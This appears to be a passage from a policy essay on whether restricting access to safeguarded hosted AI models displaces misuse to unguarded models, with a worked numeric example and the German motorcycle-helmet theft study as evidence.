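People who lose access to one service may move to another that nobody monitors. Lessig treated such moves largely as a benefit, because a country that makes wrongdoing easier to trace will drive some of it away. This helps when the harm depends on location, but it helps less with hacking, because someone who moves from an American host to a foreign one can still attack American computers.

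Whether such a move increases harm depends on how much harm the original service was preventing. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a hosted model that blocks half of their harmful requests, and that each would do one unit of harm if nothing were blocked. A restriction shuts all of them out, 60 give up, and 40 move to a model that blocks nothing. Total harm falls from 50 units to 40. But if the original host had been blocking 80 per cent of the requests, the total would rise from 20 units to 40. A restriction reduces harm only if the share of people who give up is larger than the share of harm that the original host was preventing.

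By this reasoning, closing a nudify app sacrifices almost no protection, because the app exists to fulfil harmful requests. Driving people away from a well-supervised hosted model is much riskier. Fable 5's improved safeguards blocked nearly all uses of the reported hacking technique, so if would-be hackers could switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, an order restricting Fable 5 would help only if nearly all of them gave up instead. The risk of restricting hosts of open-weight models may fall in between, depending on how carefully those hosts screen requests.

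Some evidence suggests that displacement is often incomplete. In 1980 West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Thieves who took a motorcycle on impulse rarely had a helmet with them, so they became easy to spot. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott found in 1989 that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 in that time, so most of the missing motorcycle thefts had not been replaced by car thefts. The studies of film piracy found a less consistent pattern. Many users moved to other pirate sites after some closures, while total piracy fell after others.

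Downloading another model may be easier than stealing a car, so the German result could be too optimistic for AI. People who switch to a downloaded model are likely to be the more determined ones, and a host that could have reported them to the police can no longer see what they are doing. Total misuse could fall while the remaining cases became harder to investigate. Verified access to hosted models for security work would at least give legitimate researchers less reason to switch, so investigators would have fewer innocent people to sort through among those who did.
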